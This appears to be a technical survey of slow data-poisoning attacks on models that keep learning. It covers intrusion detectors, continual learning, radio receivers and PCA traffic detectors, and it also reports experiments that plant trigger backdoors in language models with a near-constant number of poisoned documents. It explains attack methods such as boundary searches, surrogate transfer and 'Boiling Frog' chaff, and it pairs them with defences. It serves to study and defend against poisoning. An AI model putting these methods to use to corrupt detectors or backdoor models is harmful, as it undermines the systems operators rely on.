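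Rearranging the formula gives the critical share of traffic an attacker needs, $D/(1+D)$, where $D$ is the distance the centre must move, in radii. The 20 exploits needed displacements of 0.058 to 0.179 radii, so their critical shares ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Simulated attacks closely matched these values. The most distant exploit got through when the attacker had 16% of the traffic but not 14%, and the nearest got through at 6% but not 4.5%.

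On a busy website, even 5% of all requests could be expensive to generate. But the test also shows that a small displacement can be enough to get an exploit accepted. All 20 exploits lay within about a fifth of a radius of the edge, so even a detector that capped displacement at 0.1 radii would have accepted some of them.

### Altered labels and the collapse of accuracy

Margiotta and colleagues, whose attacker changes labels, treat the attack as a control problem, in which each action affects the learner's weights and, through them, all later costs. For each batch the attacker picks a number $a$ and replaces the correct label $y^{t}$ with

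$$y^{t}(1-a) + y^{*}a$$

where $y^{*}$ is the label he would like the learner to give. At $a=0$ nothing changes, and at $a=1$ the learner sees the attacker's label. Values above 1 overshoot it. The penalty for larger alterations is proportional to $Ca^2$. The attacker tries to minimise the sum of this penalty and the learner's remaining error relative to his target over the whole future, with later costs counting slightly less.

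The attack strength is $1/C$. A linear learner trained on very large batches settles $1/(C+1)$ of the way to the target. If the attack strength exceeds 1, the learner passes the halfway point, where its answers reverse and its accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. An attacker who can alter only a share $\rho$ of each batch needs a strength above $1/\rho$ to cause this, which is 20 for a share of 5%.

That last figure depends on letting the attacker overshoot the target label. In the large-batch model, applying the same $a$ to a share $\rho$ of the labels moves the learner a fraction $\rho a$ of the way to the target. With 5% of the labels, reaching halfway takes $a=10$, so the attacker would have to move each altered label ten times as far as the target label. If the attacker can't go beyond the target label, the learner moves at most 5% of the way and the collapse never happens. This too is a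 calculation from their equations. The 5% limit is close to the centroid cap of 0.053, although the detectors and attacks differ.

More precise control helps the attacker. If he can alter every label and chooses a separate $a$ for each sample, the learner settles at $1/(C/3+1)$, and the collapse occurs at a strength of one third. In simulations, a greedy attacker, who considers only the next update, did almost as well as one who knew the entire future stream, as Wang and Chaudhuri had assumed their attacker did.

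Accuracy also fell abruptly in the tests on real images, which covered four models. Margiotta and colleagues updated all the weights of a logistic regression and a small neural network for the handwritten digits, but only the last layer of two larger pretrained networks for the cats and dogs. They averaged results over ten streams of 100,000 batches each, except for the small network, for which they made single runs. The learners had no defence. The attacker could also alter every label, so these tests do not show what an attacker with a small share could achieve.

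### Attacks on a sequence of tasks

All these calculations assume that the clean data stay the same. When the clean data change, an operator may be unable to tell an attack from ordinary drift. Hu and Duan (2026) examine this problem in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* for models that train on a sequence of tasks. Each task has its own dataset, like a round for the company's detector, and earlier datasets are no longer available. To keep the model from forgetting earlier tasks, each update minimises the loss on the current data plus a penalty for moving away from the previous weights.

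Hu and Duan classify attacks by their frequency, their size and whether their effects average out. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks, $K$, grows in proportion to the total number of tasks, $T$, and infrequent if $K$ stays below a fixed number. It is unbounded if the permitted size of each disturbance grows at least in proportion to $T$, and bounded if it grows more slowly. A shifted attack changes the data in a direction that doesn't average out, while a non-shifted one adds noise with an average of zero. Hu and Duan ask whether the model's excess error still falls to zero as the number of tasks grows.

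| Poisoned tasks | Size of each disturbance | Pattern | Does the error fall to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee possible |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee possible |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Yes, with task-to-task verification |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Yes |

Slow poisoning belongs in the first row, since it pushes a little in the same direction in every round.

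The proof for that row uses a model with a single weight that must learn a number $w^*$. In each task it sees one noisy measurement of $w^*$, to which the attacker adds a constant $\Delta$. The new weight is a mixture of the measurement and the old weight, and the operator chooses the proportion $c_t$ of the old one. After $T$ tasks, the average error is

$$m_T = \Delta + (c_1c_2\cdots c_T)\,(m_0-\Delta)$$

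where $m_0$ is the error at the start. If the product of the proportions shrinks to zero, the model forgets its initial error and ends up wrong by $\Delta$. If the product does not shrink to zero, part of the initial error remains forever, even without an attack. No choice of penalty avoids both outcomes, because a model that can learn a real change of size $\Delta$ can also learn a false one.

Failing to converge means only that some error remains, and here the error is no larger than the attacker's own shift. The proof also has the attacker poison every task. If the attacker poisoned an evenly spread 5% of tasks and the model weighted all tasks equally, the same equation would give a final error of $0.05\,\Delta$, so the share of poisoned tasks still limits the damage, as it does for a centroid. The proof rules out a guarantee of zero error but, unlike Kloft and Laskov's cap, does not describe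 how large the error can be in general.

For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan propose **task-to-task verification**. An unusually large update can mean either that a malicious task is pushing a healthy model off course or that a clean task is correcting a model damaged by earlier poison, so rejecting all large updates would also block useful corrections. Their method instead compares the last two updates, combining them so that the influence of the model before those two tasks cancels out and the remaining score depends mainly on the tasks. If the score is much higher than its recent average, the operator discards both updates, since either task could be the poisoned one, and returns to the model from before them.

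For linear regression with poisoned labels, they prove that the excess error then falls at least as fast as $K^2/T$, up to a constant factor. The bound holds with a probability the operator chooses, and choosing a higher probability makes it looser. With ten poisoned tasks, $K^2/T$ is 1 after 100 tasks and 0.01 after 10,000. If the attacker instead poisons 5% of all tasks, $K^2/T$ equals $0.0025\,T$, which grows without limit, so the bound no longer guarantees that the error falls.

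Hu and Duan split two image collections into 100 tasks each and poisoned 10 at random. The score rose sharply at every attack, and discarding the flagged tasks kept accuracy close to that of an unattacked model. On one collection, accuracy alone gave hardly any sign of the attacks.

A slow attack would be much harder to catch this way. If every round contains a similar amount of poison, the recent average of the score already includes its effect, so no single round stands out. Hu and Duan consider the method unusable when nearly every task is poisoned, because the operator would have to discard nearly all of them. For frequent attacks, they instead propose a penalty that makes the model less sensitive in the directions where noise does most harm. The penalty speeds up convergence under bounded noise, but its guarantee does not cover a steady shift.

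They also compared their defences with iCaRL, an older method that mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into each update. It did better than a standard penalty-based method when 10 tasks had a shift, because clean stored examples limited how far the poison moved the model. It did significantly worse under frequent, carefully chosen noise. The benefit of a replay buffer may therefore depend on the kind of attack and on whether the stored examples are clean.

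### When the number of samples matters more than the share

In experiments on language models, adding clean data did not make a fixed amount of poison harmless, so the share of poison does not always set the limit. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice that amount.

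The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how improbable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

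The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The attack was not noticeably weaker on the largest model, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The number of poisoned samples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the attack. A later paper, *SilentCall* (2026), reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, whatever the amount of clean data, and reliable backdoors became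 common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 updates. The clean training slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned samples had been distributed among the earlier batches. The researchers compared only three cases, so they did not claim a general rule.

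One possible explanation for the contrast with the centroid is that clean data exert almost no restoring pull on a backdoor. This is an interpretation, not something these experiments established. In the notation of the previous section, a steady poison gradient $q$ at share $p$ leads to very different displacements with and without a pull:

$$|d_\infty| = \frac{p\,q}{h}\quad\text{with pull } h, \qquad |d_T| = \eta\,q\,pT\quad\text{without pull}$$

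With a pull, the eventual displacement depends only on $p$, the share of poisoned samples. Without a pull, it depends on $pT$, where $T$ is the number of updates. For batches of a fixed size, $pT$ is proportional to the total number of poisoned samples. Adding clean data therefore doesn't change the displacement, because it lowers $p$ and raises $T$ by the same factor.

Clean data always pulls on a centroid, but training on clean documents may do little to undo what a model has learned about a trigger phrase that never occurs in clean text. Such a phrase is more like the unused network protocol in the previous section.

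Some experimental details fit this reading. In the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues, the clean data that grew a hundredfold were harmless instructions. The clean samples most similar to the poisoned ones, and so most likely to counteract them, were harmful requests without the trigger followed by refusals. There were always as many of these as poisoned samples. In *SilentCall*, clean examples confined the backdoor to prompts with the trigger but did not prevent it. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models showed the bad behaviour on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. Clean data seem to have corrected the model only on the kinds of prompts they covered.

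Other evidence shows that this explanation is incomplete. The slow decay under clean training means that the pull is not quite zero. Larger models also learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution in the experiments where model size and data grew together, but can't account for the fine-tuning results, where model size stayed the same. A direct test would add the trigger to clean documents and follow it with ordinary text. If the explanation is right, the number of poisoned documents needed should rise with the number of clean documents that contain the trigger.

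The two attacks also affect different inputs. A backdoor changes the answer for inputs with a rare mark, and the experiments measured whether it worked at the end of training. Kloft and Laskov measured how far a boundary moved among ordinary inputs. For the company's intrusion detector, the limit could be either the attacker's share of the traffic or his number of samples, depending on the traffic he wants accepted. If he wants to disguise a data theft as a slightly large backup, thousands of real backups counteract his samples every week, so his share of the traffic limits how far he gets. If he sends the data over the unused protocol, a small number of samples may be enough, however much ordinary traffic there is.

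## How can an attacker who cannot see the model find effective samples?

An attacker who relies on correctly classified samples usually wants them just inside the decision boundary, where they shift it most. If he can't see the model's weights, he has to find the boundary and then keep track of it, because every update moves it, partly in response to clean data he may never see.

The attacker doesn't need to know exactly where the detector's edge is. The invented detector with centre $m$ accepts every input below an edge at $m+3$. Suppose the attacker's estimates of this edge have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. If he aims at his estimates, half of his samples land beyond the edge and raise alerts, and he gets only 46% of the push he would get if he knew the edge. If he aims half a unit below his estimates, about 95% of the samples get through and he gets 78%. (These figures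 are an original calculation.) The attack is also weaker if he doesn't follow the edge as it moves, as the earlier example without any pull from clean data showed.

Studies of black-box attacks differ in what information they give the attacker. *FRAME* (2025), a system for assessing the risks of attacks on machine learning, distinguishes attackers who get feedback from the target model, as either decisions or numerical scores, from those who only transfer samples designed on another model. It also matters whether the attacker has the real training data or only a substitute. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), "black-box" means that the attacker knows the family of classifiers but not the training procedure or the classifier itself. The paper measures the share of training labels that would have to change to reverse the classifier's answer for one chosen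 input, and finds that the average can be as low as 3%.

### Chronic poisoning of intrusion detectors

Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *BEBP*, used a detector's own answers to find its boundary. Their attacker cannot alter existing samples or labels, but he can add new samples whenever the operator retrains the detector. He knows the training data and sees how the current model classifies the inputs he tries. He does not know which learning algorithm the operator uses. Li and colleagues call the method chronic poisoning, and each round has four steps:

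1. The attacker takes random subsets of the normal training data and finds the points on the outer edge of each subset. For each edge point, he also computes the direction that leads most quickly away from the normal data.
2. He moves each point outward in that direction, checking the model's answer after every step. When the answer changes from normal to abnormal, he goes back one step and continues with steps a third as long.
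3. He keeps points that the model still classifies as normal and that lie within a set distance of the boundary, and adds them to the training data.
4. The operator trains a new model on the enlarged dataset. Its boundary lies closer to the centre of the abnormal data, and the attacker repeats the search on the new model.

The random subsets give the attacker more starting points, because a point in the middle of the full dataset can be on the edge of a subset.

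In the one-feature detector with its boundary at 0.5, an attacker might start from an edge point at 0.30 and move in steps of 0.08. The detector accepts 0.38 and 0.46 but raises an alert at 0.54. He returns to 0.46, shortens his steps, and finds that 0.487 passes and 0.513 does not. After shortening them once more, he knows that the boundary lies between 0.496 and 0.504, having tried only seven new inputs. The same search works for any type of classifier, and he can repeat it after every update to track the boundary as it moves.

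Li and colleagues tested the attack on three public collections of network data: KDDCUP99, its revised version NSL-KDD, and Kyoto 2006+, which comes from decoy machines and regular servers at Kyoto University. They attacked naive Bayes (NB), logistic regression (LR) and support vector machines (SVMs) with four kernels, the functions that determine what shapes the boundary can take. They set the poisoning ratio to 7%, ran each attack for 15 rounds and repeated it ten times. The table gives percent accuracy on samples from the same source as the training data.

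| Data | Round | NB | LR | SVM, sigmoid | SVM, polynomial | SVM, radial | SVM, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDDCUP99 | 0 | 93 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 98 | 98 |
| | 5 | 61 | 93 | 88 | 85 | 91 | 93 |
| | 10 | 43 | 87 | 81 | 79 | 88 | 88 |
| | 15 | 37 | 81 | 70 | 40 | 75 | 73 |
| NSL-KDD | 0 | 89 | 85 | 95 | 89 | 96 | 96 |
| | 5 | 77 | 88 | 81 | 82 | 83 | 88 |
| | 10 | 67 | 81 | 77 | 72 | 79 | 78 |
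| | 15 | 62 | 73 | 52 | 39 | 61 | 69 |
| Kyoto 2006+ | 0 | 95 | 98 | 97 | 93 | 98 | 99 |
| | 5 | 65 | 93 | 90 | 87 | 91 | 93 |
| | 10 | 62 | 81 | 55 | 41 | 61 | 76 |
| | 15 | 57 | 54 | 48 | 41 | 54 | 54 |

Every model lost between 12 and 56 percentage points of accuracy over the 15 rounds. In each of the first two collections, 2,000 of the 6,820 evaluation samples are normal, so a detector that never raised an alert would score 29%. The polynomial SVM finished at 40% on KDDCUP99, the same score a detector would get if it recognised all the normal traffic but caught only 15% of attacks.

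Naive Bayes lost 32 points on KDDCUP99 in the first five rounds, while the other models lost between 5 and 8. This is probably because this kind of naive Bayes describes each class separately, by the average and spread of its features. Samples at the outer edge widen the description of normal traffic, and attacks near the boundary don't narrow it. In logistic regression and SVMs, those attacks help counteract the shift in the boundary.

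The decline wasn't always steady. Over the first five rounds on NSL-KDD, logistic regression's accuracy rose from 85% to 88% on samples resembling the training data, but fell from 77% to 70% on the collection's official test data. An operator who checked only the first kind of sample would have missed the decline on other traffic. After 15 rounds, the six models scored between 44% and 56% on the official test data, down from 76% to 78% at the start.

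The position of the samples mattered, as well as their number. Li and colleagues attacked another published detector with their boundary samples and with two simpler attacks, one that added ordinary normal samples and one that mixed some of these with randomly generated inputs that the detector accepted as normal. The boundary samples reduced the share of attacks detected more than either alternative did on all three collections.

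Li and colleagues call their method black-box because the attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm. But few outsiders would know the training data of a company's detector or see its alerts. An outsider might learn only whether the company blocked his connection, and not even that if the detector raises alerts without blocking anything.

The set-up is also unusual because the operator trains each new model on everything collected so far, but only the attacker adds samples, so no new clean traffic counteracts them. The paper gives the 7% as a share of all training samples in one place and of the normal samples in another. If the attacker can add that much again in every round, poisoned samples make up between a quarter and nearly two thirds of the training set by round 15, depending on the interpretation (this range is also an original calculation). The set-up is therefore closest to the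 centroid detector that keeps all its data while the attacker supplies all the new samples. The table doesn't show how a constant 7% share would affect a detector that also receives new clean data.

The experiment also does not involve fine-tuning existing weights. Earlier poison carries over through the stored data. The same can happen through a replay buffer in a fine-tuned detector, as *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) also points out.

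It is also difficult to turn the chosen points into real traffic. The search moves points freely through a space of 41 features for the first two collections and 24 for Kyoto 2006+, but some combinations of values may be impossible in a real connection. Kloft and Laskov met the same obstacle with web requests.

### Why the best samples depend on who sets the labels

If the attacker can change labels, samples far from the boundary can be more useful than samples close to it. *Outlier-Oriented Poisoning Attack* (2024) therefore changes the labels of the samples farthest from the boundary. In the detector with the score $10x-5$ and logistic loss, a known attack at $x=1$ relabeled as normal pushes on the constant term with a strength of 0.993, compared with 0.475 for the correctly classified connection at $x=0.49$. An attacker may be able to use this stronger push if he can supply labels, for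 instance through user feedback, but not if he relies on the detector to label his samples, because it would label a sample at $x=1$ as an attack.

Samples near the boundary are also useful because few ordinary samples lie in the uncertain region between two classes. Relabelling some of these can move the boundary across that region while hardly changing accuracy on clean data. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) uses this in a backdoor attack and reports that the attack transfers well to models the attacker has not seen. The paper used ordinary offline training, so it supports choosing samples near the boundary but does not show that an attacker can keep up with a model that continues to learn.

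An attacker who can change labels may not need to locate the boundary. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on insurance claims by Kure and colleagues (2025), in which randomly changing 5% of the labels reduced the share of fraud detected from 88% to 47%. But operators are likely to notice when a detector suddenly misses about half of all fraud.

### A surrogate for a radio receiver

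An attacker who can't query the target can train a surrogate model, a stand-in whose weights he knows, and use it to design his samples. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers*, used this approach against neural networks that decode radio signals.

These receivers must keep learning because the radio channel changes when people, vehicles or the devices themselves move. Each block of data starts with 200 pilot symbols, whose content the receiver already knows. The receiver trains on these pilots as distorted by the channel, then decodes 50,000 symbols of unknown content. It is therefore a classifier with one round of training per block.

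The attacker listens to the transmissions and collects pilots. Because the pilot pattern is fixed, he can learn which received signal belongs to which symbol and train his surrogate on these pairs. He then computes a small disturbance for each pilot that increases the surrogate's error as much as possible within a set limit, and transmits it while the pilots are being sent. The real receiver then trains on altered signals with correct labels. Roughly speaking, it learns to associate a symbol with signals that look like a different symbol, so it makes more mistakes on the undisturbed data that follow.

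Such a disturbance can also work on the real receiver if both models respond to changes in the signal in similar ways. Wu and colleagues explain this with a first-order formula, which can be written as

$$\Delta L = \epsilon\,\lVert g \rVert \cos\alpha$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the increase in the real receiver's loss, $\epsilon$ is the size of the disturbance, $g$ is the gradient of the receiver's loss with respect to the signal, and $\alpha$ is the angle between this gradient and the surrogate's. If the angle is zero, the attack is as effective as if the attacker could see the receiver's weights. It has half that effect at 60 degrees and none at 90 degrees. A vulnerable receiver has a large $\lVert g \rVert$, so an attacker may do considerable damage even with a poorly matched surrogate.

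The formula describes the immediate loss on the disturbed pilot, but the attacker wants errors on later data. Wu and colleagues rely on earlier findings that inputs designed to fool a trained model are also effective as poison, so the attacker does not have to simulate every future update.

Here too, the attacker doesn't try to track the receiver's weights. The attacker trains one general surrogate on pilots from many channel conditions and eight noise levels, with 5,000 pilots at each noise level, in the hope that the surrogate will resemble the receiver closely enough however the online updates change it.

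Wu and colleagues simulated 100 blocks for four receivers. DeepSIC removes interference between the transmitted signals in steps, using a small neural network for each. Meta-DeepSIC adds meta-learning, which uses pilots from five blocks to find starting weights that adapt well to a new block. The other two receivers are a general image-style network (ResNet) and a plain network with the same design as the surrogate.

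They reported how much the attack raised the symbol error rate (the share of symbols decoded wrongly) in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale for ratios. If these figures compare error rates with and without the attack in the usual way, a 1 dB loss means 26% more errors and a 3 dB loss means twice as many. The first number in each cell is for a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, and the second is for a cleaner signal at 15 dB.

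| Channel | ResNet | Plain network | DeepSIC | Meta-DeepSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-changing, linear | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.50 / 0.43 | 0.67 / 1.40 | 0.91 / 2.0 |
| Fast-changing, nonlinear | 0.93 / 1.13 | 0.53 / 0.71 | 1.35 / 2.74 | 1.42 / 3.09 |
| Static, linear | negligible | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.71 / 1.05 | 0.72 / 1.07 |
| COST 2100 (slowly changing) | 0.12 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.61 / 2.11 | 0.78 / 1.36 |

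The attack did the most damage in the nonlinear channel, where the signal also passes through imperfect hardware. In a fast-changing channel, what the receiver learned from the last block is soon out of date, so it depends heavily on the new pilots, which the attacker has disturbed. In a static channel, much of the earlier learning should remain useful. COST 2100, a more realistic channel model, changes little from one block to the next but a lot over time. The damage there grew gradually over the blocks, and this pattern most resembles slow poisoning.

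DeepSIC was an exception to this pattern at 15 dB, where it lost more on COST 2100 than in the fast-changing linear channel. ResNet's loss in the static channel was negligible, but it was the worst of the four receivers there even without an attack because it learned poorly from such uniform data, so the small loss is not evidence of robustness.

The attack harmed Meta-DeepSIC more than DeepSIC in both fast-changing channels. Meta-learning prepares it to change a lot in response to a few pilots, which helps when the pilots are clean but makes poisoned ones more harmful. The poison can also reach it in two ways, through the current pilots and through the starting weights computed from earlier ones. In the static channel, the two receivers were nearly equal. On COST 2100 at 15 dB, Meta-DeepSIC did better than DeepSIC, so meta-learning isn't always a weakness.

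Lengthening the training sequence from 200 to 1,000 pilots per block reduced the loss in the fast-changing linear channel by 0.14 to 0.74 dB, depending on the receiver. Wu and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting, in which a model fits the details of a few samples too closely. But the extra pilots take up radio capacity, and the poisoned Meta-DeepSIC still did worse than the poisoned DeepSIC.

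The attacker disturbs every pilot in this experiment, so his poison share is 100%. The simulation also probably gives him more control than he would have in practice. It adds a separately chosen disturbance at each of the receiver's four antennas. But the attacker is supposed to have a single antenna, which sends the same signal towards all four, so he could not freely choose what arrives at each. To tailor the disturbance to each pilot, he would also need to know how it arrived at the receiver, including the noise.

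### What each attacker needs to know

The published attacks solve the problem of the moving boundary in different ways, and each solution depends on a different kind of access.

| Attack | Information the attacker uses | How he deals with updates |
|---|---|---|
| Kloft and Laskov, centroid | Traffic to the protected application | Always knows the current centre |
| Li and colleagues, intrusion detectors | Training data and the model's answers to his inputs | Searches for the boundary again after each update |
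| Wu and colleagues, radio receivers | Collected pilots and the signals he disturbs | Uses one surrogate meant to suit many conditions |

*Effectiveness Evaluation of Black-Box Data Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Models* (2024), by Zhan, Zhang and Zhou, is less clear about what the attacker must know. They updated a small neural network on five added points at a time and showed that its boundary moved. They call this a black-box attack but don't explain how someone who couldn't see the model would choose the points. Zeng and colleagues repeat the label in their survey. The experiment is evidence that the effects of repeated updates can add up, but it doesn't show that an attacker who can't see the model could produce them.

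The surrogate approach needs the least access to the target, and researchers have used it outside radio too. Chen's *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* considers an attacker who wants to corrupt the labels a platform obtains by combining many workers' answers. The attacker doesn't know how the platform combines the answers, so he plans his own against a substitute method. In tests on several real datasets, this substitution improved the attack's success rate.

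### Where transfer fails

A surrogate is only useful where its errors resemble the target's. The harder an attacker optimises his samples against the surrogate, the more likely he is to pick ones whose effect it overestimates. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) discusses this problem in backdoor attacks on language models, where the attacker chooses which set of training examples to poison. Its method uses the surrogate only to find promising sets, then chooses among them by their true effect. An attacker facing someone else's intrusion detector may have no way to measure that effect before sending his samples.

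The attacker's surrogate can also become outdated as the real model keeps learning. Suppose the company's detector learns from a new backup program that the attacker has never observed. His surrogate may still place the boundary where it was before, so samples he meant to put just inside the real boundary may now raise alerts or lie too far from it to push it much. Retraining the surrogate would require recent data that reflect the same change. A general surrogate like the one for radio receivers avoids some of this work, but it may not match a model that has adapted to one company's traffic.

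Recent attacks on models that continue to train often assume the attacker has partial knowledge. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) poisons data used to fine-tune a world model, which predicts the consequences of an agent's actions so that the agent can plan. The attacker can change a limited part of the recorded data, for example by compromising the system that logs it, and aims to worsen the agent's long-term performance. In the main experiments, the attacker knows the model's design, original weights and fine-tuning loss. The paper presents these experiments as a worst-case test and adds a grey-box version in which the attacker doesn't know the exact weights.

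*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) used a surrogate model to attack test-time adaptation, in which a deployed model updates itself on the unlabelled inputs it classifies. The attack still worked when the attacker could see neither the current weights nor other users' data, but it did less damage than with full access.

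## How does misclassification grow with the number of rounds?

The error that slow poisoning causes can rise a little in every round, rise and then level off, or hardly change for many rounds and then jump. All three patterns appear in published experiments. An attacker gains little by continuing once the error has levelled off. A defender who expects a gradual rise in error may get no warning before a jump.

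### Steady growth: the Boiling Frog attack

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) gives an early example of gradual growth. It attacks a detector that looks for unusual traffic volumes in backbone networks, which carry traffic between cities. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most.

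The detector records the volume on every link at five-minute intervals, so each measurement is a point in a space with one dimension per link. The test network, Abilene, had 54 links by the researchers' count, but its normal traffic varied mostly along four directions. The detector treats the space spanned by these four directions as normal. It splits each measurement into a part inside this space and a remainder $y_a$ outside it, and raises an alert if

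$$\lVert y_a\rVert^2 > Q$$

where $Q$ is a threshold set from past traffic.

The attacker plans a denial-of-service flood, which sends a victim so much traffic that it can't serve anyone else. The flood follows a fixed route, so it shifts the measurement in a fixed direction. If $\varphi$ is the angle between that direction and the normal space, a flood that shifts the measurement by a distance $F$ leaves a remainder of $F\sin\varphi$. Leaving aside the remainder from ordinary traffic, the largest flood that can pass is

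$$F_{\max} = \frac{\sqrt{Q}}{\sin\varphi}$$

An attacker who turns the normal space towards his route, from 90 degrees to 30, can therefore send a flood twice as large without an alert. At 10 degrees, it can be nearly six times as large. (These figures are an original calculation that assumes a constant threshold.)

To turn the space, the attacker adds extra traffic, called chaff, along the route before the flood. A constant stream would have no effect, because PCA first subtracts each link's average, so he has to vary the amount. He can switch the chaff on and off at random, but adding most of it when the link is already busy works better. The chaff then rises and falls with the ordinary traffic, which increases the variance more than the same volume at random times would. To do this, he has to know the current traffic on the link where he enters the network.

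Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of the floods. When one week of chaff raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 4%, that rate doubled, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. When the attacker instead increased the volume by 5% each week, the detector missed 50% of the floods after three weeks. Rubinstein and colleagues called this slower method Boiling Frog, after the folk tale of a frog that does not notice its water slowly heating up.

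*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) explains why a slow start helps the attacker. The operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything the current detector flagged. A large burst of chaff might be flagged and never reach the training data. A small amount is more likely to get through and turn the normal space slightly towards the route, so the next detector lets a little more chaff through. The attacker can then increase the amount again.

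Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, compared four schedules that increased the amount of chaff by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. The amount doubles in about five weeks at 15%, about 14 weeks at 5% and about 70 weeks at 1%. The two faster schedules greatly increased the share of floods that went undetected within a few weeks. The two slower schedules took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice.

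The 2008 figures do not show clearly how much traffic the slow method saves. If the 5% applies to the total volume on the links, traffic in the third week is about 16% above its original level, so the 50% result needed more chaff than the one-week attack with its 10% increase. In Nelson's schedules, the percentage applies to the chaff instead. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* reports that Boiling Frog attacks needed much less chaff for only a moderately longer poisoning period. The 2009 paper also claims that these attacks can match the rate of missed floods that faster attacks achieve, with far less chaff.

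Misclassification grows steadily partly because the attacker sends more chaff each week. This operator builds each week's model from that week's data alone, so old chaff affects the new model only by influencing what the earlier detector removed. If the attacker sent the same amount every week, misclassification would probably rise for a few weeks, as the detector removed less of the chaff, and then level off. In Li and colleagues' chronic poisoning, by contrast, the old poison stayed in the training data.

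### ANTIDOTE, a detector that resists large outliers

To counter their own attack, Rubinstein and colleagues built a more robust detector, also called ANTIDOTE. Ordinary PCA finds directions with a large variance. Variance is calculated from each sample's squared distance from the average, so a few extreme measurements can dominate it. ANTIDOTE instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their own median.

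Suppose five measurements on a link are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Their variance is 2 and their median absolute deviation is 1. If chaff raises the 12 to 40, the variance rises to about 150, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. An attacker who relies on occasional peaks therefore has much less influence on the directions that ANTIDOTE chooses.

ANTIDOTE also sets its alert threshold by fitting a Laplace distribution to the remainders, whereas the original formula assumes a normal distribution. Large remainders were more common in the network data than a normal distribution predicts, and a Laplace distribution allows for more of them.

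Nelson tested the PCA detector and ANTIDOTE on each of the network's 144 routes after a week of chaff that raised traffic by 10%. Without poisoning, the two performed about equally well. The chaff seriously weakened the PCA detector's ability to separate floods from normal traffic but affected ANTIDOTE only slightly. The 2009 paper reports that ANTIDOTE protected nearly all routes, and that moderate amounts of chaff reduced the PCA detector's performance to near random guessing. Rubinstein and colleagues had already found that giving PCA more directions did not help.

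A median is robust to extreme values only while they are a minority. An attacker could also move the median absolute deviation by poisoning more than half of the five-minute intervals, but he would have to send chaff for most of the week. The one-week results do not measure how well ANTIDOTE withstands a patient attacker, whose chaff stays close to the range of ordinary traffic.

### Levelling off: what an attacker gains by planning

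In Kloft and Laskov's work, the centroid's displacement levels off when the share of poisoned samples stays constant, because clean samples pull the centroid back. Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who chooses both how far to push a model and how strongly to hold it there.

Their attacker intercepts each incoming sample and may change it before the model learns from it. He knows the update rule, the current model and all samples so far, but not the future ones. In each round he pays

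$$g_t = \lambda\, g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{per}}(z_t, a_t)$$

The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, measures how far the model is from the one the attacker wants. The second penalises changing the clean sample $z_t$ into $a_t$. The attacker tries to minimise the total over all rounds, with each round counting 1% less than the one before.

The attacker doesn't know the future samples, so he draws a plausible sequence of them from the data he has seen and uses it to plan his changes for the next rounds. He carries out only the first change, sees what happens, and plans again. This is model predictive control, a standard method in the car and chemical industries. A greedy attacker, by contrast, optimizes only for the current round.

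In one experiment, a learner tracked the centres of two clusters of numbers around −1 and +1. Its estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to move them to −3 and +3, so the clean data pulled them the opposite way. The attackers' total costs after 500 rounds were as follows.

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Planning, with repeated replanning | 1,265 |
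| Planning, knows all future samples | 1,256 |

Greedy attacks reduced the cost by only 7%, while planning reduced it by 65%. Knowing the future stream hardly helped.

A simplified calculation shows why the greedy attacker does so badly. Suppose one centre is at 2, its target is 3, and the learner moves the centre by 1% of the distance to each new sample. With $\lambda = 10$, as in the experiment, the best change for the current round alone shifts the sample by about 0.1, which moves the centre 0.001 towards the target. The clean part of the sample, which averages 1, moves the centre back by about 0.01. The centre therefore falls until it settles near 1.18, far from the target.

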